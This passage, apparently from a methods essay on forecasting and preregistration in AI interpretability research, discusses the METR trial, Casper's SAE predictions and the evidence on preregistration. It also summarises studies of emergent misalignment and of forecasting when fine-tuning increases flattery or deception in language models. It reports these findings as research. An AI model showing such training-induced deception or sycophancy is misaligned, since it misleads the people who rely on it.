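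All these rates also depend on how the answers are scored. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The paper counted answers under 30 for alignment as misaligned and excluded answers under 50 for coherence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used the same framework but excluded only answers under 30 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate can also fail to distinguish a loss of ability from a change in behaviour, although such rates capture the overall size of the effect reasonably well.

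A forecast question must therefore specify the test questions, the judge and both cut-offs, or respondents will have to guess what counts as "broadly misaligned".

### Developers who expected to be faster

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, collected forecasts for a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. It asked the developers how much time the tools would save, and asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result.

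| Forecast or result | Effect of AI tools on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the tasks | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

All the groups got the direction wrong, which makes it hard to claim it was obvious that AI tools slow down people who already know their code. Many readers would surely have claimed this if METR had published only the measured result. The forecasts also show that agreement among experts can be weak evidence. The economists and machine-learning researchers gave nearly the same wrong answer, perhaps because they had read the same reports about AI coding.

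The developers' estimates after the tasks are the most instructive, because they had done the work by then and still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Researchers who remember an interpretability tool saving them weeks may be making the same mistake.

METR has since found signs of a speed-up. In February 2026 it reported that developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, and the range again included a slowdown. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving may well be larger. The later figures don't make the 2025 forecasts any more accurate, because those forecasts were about the tools of early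 2025.

### Language models as forecasters

Recruiting human forecasters is slow, and some will have already heard the result. A language model can answer thousands of questions overnight, so several teams have tested whether its forecasts are accurate.

Wen, Si and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), gave forecasters two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas from language research, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. This model was right 64.4% of the time on those ideas and 77% of the time on the full test set. OpenAI's o3, without that training, did no better than chance, even with the same search tool.

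A model might score well because its training data included the results. Wen and colleagues therefore tested on 1,585 pairs from papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. They also tested on ideas whose results nobody had published, where accuracy was 63.6%. This is still better than guessing, but the fall from 77% is a reason for caution. The unpublished ideas may have been harder to compare, or published papers, which mostly report successes, may contain hints about which method did better.

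A model may have seen a paper's result even if the paper was published after the model's training cutoff. The *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment appeared in January 2026, but its main result had been public since February 2025. A model trained on text up to the middle of 2025 could "predict" that result because the preprint was in its training data. It is safer to ask about experiments that nobody has run yet.

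Luo and colleagues (2024) used something closer to Evans's mixed list in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results*. They showed forecasters two versions of a paper's abstract, one real and one with the findings altered. Language models picked the real one 81% of the time, and neuroscientists 63%. The team also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The task is easier than an ordinary forecast because forecasters are shown the real result and only have to recognise it.

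### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Emergent misalignment was a surprise when it was first found, but by 2026 it was the subject of a forecasting benchmark. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 questions of the form "If we train this model on this dataset, will this kind of bad behaviour increase?" The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of behaviour, including flattery and deception. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and tested them with multiple-choice questions. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model.

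Leading language models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a probability. The team measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A model asked to forecast the effects of its own training did worse than chance. Some of the models are recent enough to have been trained on a lot of text about emergent misalignment, but that evidently wasn't enough for them to predict when it would occur.

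The team's own forecaster scored 0.80. It splits the question into four parts:

1. How often has this behaviour increased in earlier training runs?
2. How consistently does the dataset push towards it?
3. How strongly does the dataset push towards any of the 16 behaviours?
4. How often does the model already behave this way?

A language model reads a sample of the data to answer the second and third questions, and a simple statistical formula combines all four answers. The formula relies almost entirely on the third answer, which fits the idea that such training changes a model's general character.

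Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on five models and several datasets that it had never encountered. They chose the five most capable models because the forecaster would be used in practice to predict how a stronger model will behave from experience with weaker ones. The forecaster did better than one that could see how weaker models behaved after training on the same data.

Its probabilities are less impressive. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, was 0.134, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but because the behaviour increased in only about 22% of the test cases, always answering 22% would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78) without reading any data. The forecaster's score is a little over a fifth lower than that. The multiple-choice questions are also only a stand-in for how a model behaves in conversation.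 When the team used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

### Whether a model's forecast could be a neutral prior

It would be convenient if researchers could use a language model's forecast, based on their research plan, as the prior for a sceptical reader. The model has no career stake in the result or personal ties to the team, and anyone with access to the same version can repeat the query.

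A language model's forecast is neutral only if the researcher can't steer it. Someone who wants a result to look surprising can try five models with ten wordings each and report the lowest of the fifty probabilities. A plan can prevent this by specifying the model's version, the exact prompt, the number of repeats and the rule for averaging the answers. It helps to include two wordings, one that presents the claim as the team's hypothesis and one that presents it as a rival's. If the average falls from 75% to 45% between them, the forecast depends heavily on the wording.

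Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Wen's team and Chen's both found that general-purpose models were close to chance until someone trained them for the task or broke the question into parts. Neither project was about circuits or features, so there is little reason to trust an untested model's 30% forecast for the "keys to the cabinet" heads. The team could test the same model on forty finished circuit experiments that it can't have read about, such as unpublished ones from other groups. If roughly 30% of the outcomes it rated about 30% likely had occurred, its forecast would deserve some weight. Forty cases would give only a rough estimate of the model's calibration, and interpretability researchers may struggle to find even that many.

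For now, the team should include a model's forecast in the survey but list it separately from the human ones. It should switch off web search so that the model can't find the team's code, which is in a public repository. It should also use a fresh session with a model that has had no part in the project. The AI agent that ran the 31 trial searches has already seen which heads looked important, so its forecast would reflect the pilot results rather than what an outsider would expect.

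## Scoring predictions and reporting departures from the plan

When the colleague opens the sealed "keys to the cabinet" sentences, the team will have a result to compare with its own four probabilities and some forecasts from outsiders. It must then decide which predictions came true, score the forecasts, and report where it departed from the plan.

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper publicly gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. The paper appeared on 21 May and described features found inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. That day, in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), Casper called it "full of brilliant experiments" but concluded that it had underperformed expectations.

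### Ten predictions about one paper

The table shortens Casper's items and adds two ways of scoring them.

| The paper will include | Probability | Happened? | Points for the paper | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Edits that turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
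| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| A model that lacks unforeseen harmful abilities while the SAE is active | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Detecting anomalies without having seen examples | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
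| Adversarial training that perturbs the SAE's features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** | **0.2226** |

Under Casper's rule, the paper earns 1 − p points for doing something that Casper had given probability p, and loses p points for not doing it. The total is therefore the number of items that happened minus the number expected, or 3 − 3.74.

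This rule scores the paper, not the forecaster. Someone who gave 0% to all ten items would have scored the paper at +3, and someone who gave 100% to all ten would have scored it at −7, but neither score would be evidence of good forecasting.

The forecaster's Brier score is the last column's total divided by ten, or about 0.022. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the person who gave 0% to everything would have scored 0.30. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes an item has a 20% chance, the expected score is 0.16 for answering 20% (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04) and 0.20, which is worse, for rounding down to 0%. Under Casper's rule for papers, however, a forecaster who wanted the paper to look good could state lower probabilities.

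A score of 0.022 is excellent, but the questions were fairly easy. Casper had noted beforehand that earlier papers had already done the first three things. A reader who gave 90% to whatever had been done before and 10% to the rest would have scored 0.010, better than Casper. Casper's own probabilities also implied a much worse score, about 0.10 on average, because events with a 20% or 25% chance should sometimes happen. Casper was either a little underconfident or lucky. If the items were independent, there was a 25% chance that all ten would turn out the way Casper thought more likely, so luck could easily explain the score.

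### Whether the paper underperformed

A shortfall of 0.74 is unremarkable given Casper's own probabilities. If the ten items are independent, the variance of the number that happen is the sum of p(1 − p), which is 1.04. The standard deviation is then 1.02, so the shortfall is about 0.7 standard deviations. The chance that the paper would do three or fewer of the ten things was 43%.

The items were probably positively correlated, since a team that beat baselines on one task would be more likely to beat them on another. That would usually make the count more variable and the shortfall even less surprising.

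A different verdict on one disputed item could also have made the paper's score positive. Casper's heading for the sixth item mentions finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. Only the explanation below it says that the method would have to compete with screening the training data to be useful. Casper treated this as a requirement when scoring the paper. A judge who read only the heading might have given the paper credit, which would have made its score 4 − 3.74 = +0.26.

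Zack Davis, a reader, raised a version of this problem by asking whether the paper's demonstrations of steering the model with features counted as a practical task. Casper answered that they counted for the third item but not for the sixth or tenth, because the team had chosen edits that suited its features instead of starting with a fixed list, and had not compared SAEs with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Casper admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE requires so much computing before the first edit. Casper's verdict seems right, but the heading alone would not have been enough to reach it.

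The charge of underperformance has a firmer basis than the score. Regardless of what anyone had predicted, the paper did not show that SAEs beat other methods at anything an engineer needs. Aaron Scher made a similar complaint in the replies, noting that the paper had almost no comparisons with other methods and no benchmarks. Scher also found texts about dangerous AI that barely activated the "AI risk" feature, and worried that such features would miss many relevant texts. Tian and colleagues later measured this weakness on a large scale.

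Others thought Casper was too harsh. Chris Leong argued that it was important to learn whether the technique works on large models, and that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. Leong would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing robustness within a year. Stating the disagreement this way is useful because it sets a date. A reader called sanxiyn compared the paper to a profitable company whose shares fall because investors had expected more. The comparison is fair, though by Casper's numbers the paper fell only slightly short of expectations.

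Casper also suspected Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting its research as safety work mainly to improve its reputation, though the score of −0.74 is not evidence of anyone's motives. His evidence included a policy memo from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which said that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic's researchers had clearly said otherwise, and Neel Nanda blamed the firm. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair, but still thought that broad claims about interpretable features had contributed to the misconception.

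### A deadline that depends on the next paper

Later in 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Casper gave a 60% chance to fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, and between 10% and 20% to each of the others. Nearly every item now required the method to be competitive with suitable baselines, which removed the ambiguity in the sixth item of the first list.

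Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to using "the next paper" as the deadline, calling it a "really fragile resolution criterion" because it depends on what a team considers enough for one paper. If the company's interpretability team succeeded at any one of the eight, Shah wrote, it would probably publish that result alone without waiting for more. Shah added that it might also publish a negative result, or something unrelated to practical uses. He recommended predicting what would happen by a given date instead.

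Casper replied that the probabilities added up to 165%, and that an expected 1.65 successes in the next paper did not seem crazy. Casper also promised not to complain much if the paper did one thing very well. But under the scoring rule, that paper would get 1 − 1.65 = −0.65. If a lab achieved all eight things in eight separate papers, its first paper would appear to underperform.

Another reader suggested that Casper must have meant the next *big* paper, and that a big paper would not report a negative result. This reading makes the 165% figure more plausible, but it also excludes the papers most likely to count against SAEs. The reader agreed that dates would be better, since an undated prediction gives little information about how fast the field will move.

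Evidence can also come from people the prediction doesn't cover. Ananya Joshi reported that SAEs worked well for steering a model's topic, depending on how representative the SAE was, and offered this as evidence on Casper's fifth new prediction. This result may bear on whether the method works, but Casper's predictions were about three named labs.

Casper promised to score the second list the same way as the first. In the post, the items from May have ticks and crosses, but all eight items on the second list still have question marks. A forecaster can save readers a search by adding each verdict and its date beside the original prediction. For the 60% item, a more durable wording would be: "By 31 December 2025, at least one of the three labs will publish a case in which an SAE removes a harmful behaviour at least as well as fine-tuning does, with no greater loss of other abilities."

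### Markets on SAE results

Someone turned Casper's first list into a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions. The question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, would resolve as YES if researchers publicly accomplished at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator agreed with Casper that the first three had happened and the others had not. The creator briefly invited counter-arguments, then resolved the question as NO on 2 June 2025. An earlier copy of the page shows a probability of 16%.

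The NO result gives limited information about SAEs. Three of the ten items were already done, so a YES required five of the seven hard ones, and anywhere from zero to four further successes would have produced a NO. Ten separate questions would have shown which uses had worked.

Nanda posted a broader question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, about whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. The forecast was 63% when Casper made the second list. Casper praised the question's rules, but thought the forecast was surprisingly low and would have bet on a higher figure.

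When many teams try, one may beat the baselines by chance, and a single success is enough for a YES. The rules can reduce this risk by requiring that the result hold on new data or that a second team replicate it.

A much smaller market, Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable*, took another approach to settling its question. It linked to a complete published method for comparing features and set a significance threshold of p = 0.1. Its creator explained that p = 0.05 had been hard to reach without many samples, said they had no inside information, and promised not to trade after an initial bet. The threshold is a problem because a significant result normally shows that two things differ, while the question asked whether the features were *equally* interpretable. It would have been better to state how large a difference would still count as equal. An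 early copy of the page shows only two traders, so its 50% estimate reflected very few people's views.

### What to report when the plan changes

A reader needs four facts about each deviation: what changed, when it changed relative to the results, why it changed, and what the planned analysis showed or would have shown. The last is the easiest to leave out and usually the most informative. If the planned analysis can't be run, the researcher should say so and explain what is known about the likely effect of the deviation.

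Suppose the "keys to the cabinet" team's main prediction fails, with a cut of only 41% instead of at least 50%. Its invented deviation log might look like this:

| Change | When | Reason | Planned analysis | Changed analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a newer version of the software | Before opening the sealed sentences | The old version no longer installs | Cannot be run; both versions gave the same pilot results | 41% cut |
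| Removed four sentences | After opening them, before running the model | The verbs were misspelled | 41% cut | 41% cut |
| Overwrote the heads at every word, not only the last one before the verb | After seeing that the prediction had failed | The heads may pass on the plural earlier | 41% cut | 58% cut |

The new software and the misspelled verbs need only a line each. The switch to every word needs more than a line, because the team made it after the prediction failed and it would turn that failure into a success. The team's reason is sensible, and 58% may well be the better estimate of what the heads do. But the team might not have looked for a reason to switch if the first result had been 55%. The abstract should therefore report, as the plan requires, that the circuit was not confirmed, and describe the 58% as a lead.

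In 2025, Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a late change of this kind well. They had no registered plan, but their post described the original analysis, the change and the reason for it. They were testing whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and the first results were disappointing. They suspected that their SAEs had missed features specific to chat, because they had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user messages rather than on real conversations. Further training on conversations helped, but linear probes still did better. The post shows the results from before and after the further training.

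A late change should worry readers more when it favors the reported result. Here, the extra training gave SAEs a second chance and they still lost, which strengthens the negative conclusion. If it had put them ahead, readers would have wanted a new test before believing the result.

The team also disclosed a change that slightly favoured the ordinary probes over SAEs. Using SAE features, it had found accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed them. The ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on those differences and done worse on new data. The team thought, however, that it could probably have found the differences without SAEs.

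### When a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis

A prediction can fail because the hypothesis is false or because the measurement doesn't work. In the earlier test, a correct explanation passes 80% of the time and a false one 10%. If the explanation fails, its odds are multiplied by 0.2 / 0.9, so a reader who gave it a 50% chance of being correct should now give it about 18%. Suppose instead there was an even chance that the measurement was broken, in which case any explanation would fail 90% of the time. A correct explanation would then fail 55% of the time, and the reader should give it about a 38% chance after the failure. The failure would also raise the probability that the measurement was broken from 50% to 62%.

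Researchers can therefore sometimes reasonably blame the measurement for a failed prediction, but anyone who had the same doubts about it beforehand should also have found a success less convincing. A *positive control* helps to distinguish a faulty measurement from a wrong prediction. The researcher runs the same measurement on a case where the answer is already known, and writes down beforehand that the test is void if the measurement gets that answer wrong. Palm and colleagues' plan for the walking robots lacked such a condition.

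In the DeepMind study, Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on other datasets, with kinds of jailbreak that the probes had not encountered. They expected probes that used only a few SAE features to do worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. With five or more features, these probes were nearly perfect on the familiar data but did worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar data, "the opposite of what we predicted". The ordinary probes served as something close to a positive control. They were almost perfect on both kinds of data, so the model's activations contained the information needed for the task.

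It is harder to decide what the failure is evidence against. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended, or that the concept exists and the SAE failed to learn it. Marks argued that the test hardly concerned SAEs, because even a perfect one might not help. The prediction also assumed that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and Marks had never thought the case for that assumption was strong.

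Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Nanda had changed course partly because of this test, but also because several other practical tests had failed and researchers had found many faults in SAEs, including missing features.

Marks seems right about this test, and Nanda about the series. One failure can be due to a bad auxiliary assumption, but different tasks rely on different assumptions, so each further failure makes it less likely that bad assumptions explain them all. Marks also drew a useful distinction between results that count against SAEs and results that count against the need for interpretability in general. The first group includes faults in SAEs themselves, such as poor reconstruction of a model's activations. The near-success of partly random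 SAEs, which Korznikov and colleagues reported, also belongs in this group. The second group includes cases where a simple method that doesn't involve interpretability does a task just as well.

How much a result should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed before. Marks had long treated SAEs as an approximate tool and so had little to revise, but conceded that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to change their minds.

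Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be poor at acting on concepts people already know but are especially good at discovering ones they don't. This account fits both the failures and the successes, including the DeepMind team's discovery of the formatting differences. But Peng, Movva and colleagues proposed it after many of the results were in, so, like any other late explanation, it needs to be tested on new cases. A researcher could list ten untried tasks, mark which ones involve discovery, and predict that SAEs will beat strong baselines mainly on those.

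### Moving a finding from confirmatory to exploratory

The "keys to the cabinet" team can still use its 58%. It should first report the failed prediction in the abstract and the main table, where it would have reported a success. It should then present the new result under a heading such as "Exploratory analysis", along with the result that prompted it and the number of other changes the team tried. A statement such as "We tried six variations after the prediction failed, and this had the largest effect" gives readers a fair idea of how much luck could have contributed.

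The team then needs new sentences to test the idea that the heads act at earlier words. The colleague could seal another 20 pairs of nouns, and the team could register a prediction that overwriting the heads at every word will cut the preference by at least 50%, perhaps with a credence of 65%. If that prediction holds, the paper can report one failed prediction and one successful one, in that order.

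Researchers sometimes have to downgrade a claim after publishing it. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the sparse-probing study, first described their work in an optimistic post subtitled "Absolutely something!" When better baselines removed most of the advantage, they added a notice that the results were "now substantially more negative". They also explained which findings had changed and kept the old title visible in a note, so anyone who had cited the earlier version could see what to correct.

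## Whether advance commitment reduces storytelling

Better baselines led Kantamneni and Engels to correct their optimistic post, so researchers can catch some storytelling without a registered plan. Most of the evidence on whether preregistration catches more comes from psychology and medicine, where people have registered studies for long enough to compare them with unregistered ones.

### Positive results with and without a plan

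Nobody can directly observe a researcher changing a hypothesis after seeing the data. Most comparisons therefore count how often studies report a positive result, usually defined as one that supports the hypothesis. If researchers without a plan adjust their hypotheses or analyses to fit the data, they should report positive results more often than researchers with one.

| Field | What researchers did beforehand | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
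|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Registered report | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology | Preregistration, usually unreviewed | 69% | 68% |
| Sports science | Preregistration | 46% | 57% |
| Links between brain measures and psychology | Preregistration | 81% | 97% |
| Parapsychology | Preregistration with a reviewed plan | 16% | 47% |
| Large heart-disease trials | Compulsory registration | 8% | 57% |

Each row defines a positive result differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

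The first row comes from *An Excess of Positive Results*, in which Scheel and colleagues (2021) checked the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The ordinary papers' rate of positive results, 96%, is too high to be an honest record. If 90% of psychologists' hypotheses were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect that exists (its *power*), about 81.5% of results would be positive (0.9 × 0.9, plus false positives from 5% of the remaining tenth). To reach 96%, both figures would have to be above 95%. Choi notes that existing research contradicts even 90%.

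In a registered report, however, reviewers also improve the plan, and the journal promises to publish whatever the result. The 52-point gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a dated plan.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) examined preregistration alone, leaving out registered reports. It paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year, and found almost identical shares of positive results. Effects were a little smaller on average in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but chance could explain the difference. The preregistered studies more often included a power analysis (55% against 23%) and had larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116).

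This near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The team's 99% confidence interval is compatible with a preregistered rate from about 55% to 79%. The team also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, it looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. For the others, it counted every result that was not a routine check or labelled exploratory. That count probably included results nobody had predicted, which would lower the unregistered rate and hide a difference. Two earlier comparisons, which mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistration, found lower rates in the preregistered groups (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%).

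*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. Registration alone made no detectable difference, and many registrations were too vague to constrain the analysis. Trials with a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking and less publication bias.

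Parapsychology is an unusual test of preregistration because, if psychic powers don't exist, as most scientists believe, every positive result is an error, and a lower share of positive results means fewer errors. Wiseman and Watt studied a registry at the University of Edinburgh whose administrators review each confirmatory plan and ask for changes to almost every one. Of 100 hypotheses registered there, 16% were significant, compared with 47% of 204 unregistered ones. They suggest that this registry outperformed those in psychology because its administrators scrutinise the plans. But 16% is still about three times what chance alone should produce, so the reviews did not remove every fault. For example, participants may sometimes have picked up cues through their ordinary senses.

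In sports science, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) call the 11-point gap they found in *The Uptake of Preregistration* negligible. That seems too dismissive, because they chose their sample size on the assumption that a gap of about ten points would matter in practice. Preregistered papers were also about twice as likely to report that a hypothesis had failed outright (28% against 15%). The brain research figures come from *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, which found only 26 preregistered studies among 515.

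### Papers that depart from their plans

A plan can't do much if researchers ignore it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their plans. Two studies followed the plan completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that they did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). The true rate of undisclosed departures could be higher, because the raters gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, and had already set aside 11 plans that were hard to identify or had too little detail to check. Some departures were small, though, such as a sample slightly larger than planned.

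*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers (28% of its sample) either followed their plan or disclosed every departure from it. Wiseman and Watt report that in about a third of registered medical trials, the main outcome in the paper differs from the one in the registration.

Hypotheses often change between preregistration and publication. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, from van den Akker's team, compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. Over half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, over half added one, and 18% reversed the direction of one. Changing a predicted fall to a predicted rise looks very much like storytelling. But the team did not find good evidence that added or changed hypotheses were more likely to have significant results, so carelessness may explain many of the changes.

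Of the 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different one or none. In most of these papers, then, the researchers had not committed in advance to the hypothesis they reported. Bennett and colleagues conclude that preregistration has limited effectiveness in their field. An equally good reading is that their comparison is weak evidence about what happens when researchers do commit.

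Choi cites an estimate that nearly half of the studies preregistered on the Open Science Framework remain unpublished, often because the researchers found no clear positive result.

These audits were possible only because the plans existed. Without a plan, a change of hypothesis usually leaves no trace. But a plan helps only if somebody compares it with the paper, and Claesen's team found this laborious, partly because researchers often changed their terminology between the two. A table in the paper listing each registered prediction beside its result would save readers most of that work.

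Van den Akker's team gave a good example of disclosure in its own comparison of psychology studies. It had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect, but then decided that including them would make the two groups less comparable. It explained the change and reported both analyses, which gave nearly the same results.

### Why the comparisons do not settle the cause

Researchers usually choose whether to preregister, and Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that those who do may be more junior or more conscientious. A conscientious researcher might have reported fewer false positives even without a plan, which would make preregistration look more effective than it is. Researchers may also choose to preregister the claims they doubt most, and doubtful claims fail more often.

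Other differences between preregistered and non-preregistered studies could hide a real benefit. Studies with larger samples detect more true effects, and these extra positive results could offset a drop in false positives. Van den Akker's team still found no difference after adjusting for sample size, but called this a crude check.

Compulsory registration leaves researchers no choice about whether to register. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that tested drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, showed a benefit on the main outcome. Only two of the 25 later trials, all of which were registered before publication, showed a benefit.

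The best clue that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the declared one. If researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials might have looked successful, not far below the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin examined other explanations too. Researchers compared treatments with placebos about equally often in both periods, and left few trials of this size unpublished. The list of trials also suggests that the main reason isn't that many early trials measured something easier to change than the death rate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. Among trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, about half of the early ones showed a benefit, compared with one of about twenty later ones.

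Even so, the trials all switched to registration at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. For example, approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, and the later trials may have tested weaker treatments.

The most prominent attempt to show a benefit of preregistration directly was a 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues, which reported that studies using preregistration and other rigorous practices had produced highly replicable findings. Critics pointed out that the project had no control group, so it could not show that those practices made the findings replicable. They also found that the team had not preregistered its main claim about preregistration, and the journal retracted the paper.

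There is also little evidence that preregistration protects people from hindsight bias. *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* (Rubin) reports that Blank and colleagues (2026) asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. Those who had preregistered gave much the same answers as those who hadn't (a correlation of −0.01). But a written prediction can be useful without changing how expected a result feels, because the researcher can still look up what they predicted.

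*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* concludes that early evidence suggests the reforms in psychology are working. This fits registered reports, for which the evidence is fairly strong though not conclusive, but it overstates the evidence for unreviewed preregistration. Results there are mixed, and preregistration seems to help mainly when the plan is detailed and someone checks it.

### Criticisms and replies

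Critics including Szollosi and colleagues (2020), whom Choi cites, say that preregistration distracts from the bigger problem that many theories are underdeveloped. Suppose a researcher registers the prediction that a feature will fire on at least eight of ten new sentences about watermelons, and it does. The researcher still can't explain why the network has this feature or what it does there. Heap and colleagues showed that features from networks with random parameters can do about as well on tests of this kind.

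The criticism that a plan cannot supply a missing theory is most convincing as a warning against registering too early. Drafting a plan can still show a researcher that the theory is missing. A researcher who tries to write down what a rival explanation predicts may find that it predicts the same result as their own, and they learn this before running the experiment.

Devezer and colleagues (2021) argue that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid inference, and both claims seem right. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Tightening the threshold for each test to 0.25% lowers this to about 5% without any plan. A plan can also lock in a bad measure, as happened with Li and Li's lenient definition of harm.

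But readers can correct for 20 tests only if they know that 20 were run. A researcher who reports the best result from an AI agent's overnight search may not know how many tests it ran either. A detailed plan is useful mainly as evidence of how many chances a claim had to succeed, and a complete log of runs can provide the same evidence.

Rubin has argued that transparency at the time of publication can achieve much of what preregistration does. If the data, code and reasoning are public, readers can try other analyses and judge the argument for themselves. This objection to preregistration is stronger in interpretability than in psychology, because anyone can download GPT-2 and repeat an ablation in minutes. Miller and colleagues reran the test behind the 87% score of the "John and Mary" circuit and found how much the score depended on the method, without needing an advance plan from the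 original team.

However, open code doesn't show which explanations a researcher considered and dropped. In the earlier example of ten possible stories, readers overrated the published one because they didn't know about the other nine, and publishing the code would not have corrected this. A team can easily combine open reporting, which is better at exposing flexibility in methods, with dated predictions, which are better at exposing flexibility in explanations.

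Some researchers fear that fixed plans leave no room for creativity. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and rated the registered reports much higher for rigour. This is reassuring about studies that suit the format, but the study didn't measure how many good ideas never became registered reports.

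### Machine-learning papers with dated predictions

No published study appears to have compared interpretability papers that stated their predictions in advance with papers that did not. In a summary of *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues warn against generalising their results to other fields, so interpretability researchers can't assume the results apply to their own.

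Advance commitment could reduce storytelling more or less in interpretability than in other fields. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* compares kinds of research by how easy it is to run another experiment and how many defensible choices the researcher has. Psychology experiments involve many choices but are hard to repeat, while machine-learning benchmarks are easy to repeat but have fixed test sets that leave fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents are easy to repeat and involve many choices, and so does most circuit research. This gives researchers more opportunity for storytelling, so a registered plan could prevent more of it. But they can also more easily run the whole study before registering it, which would defeat the plan's purpose.

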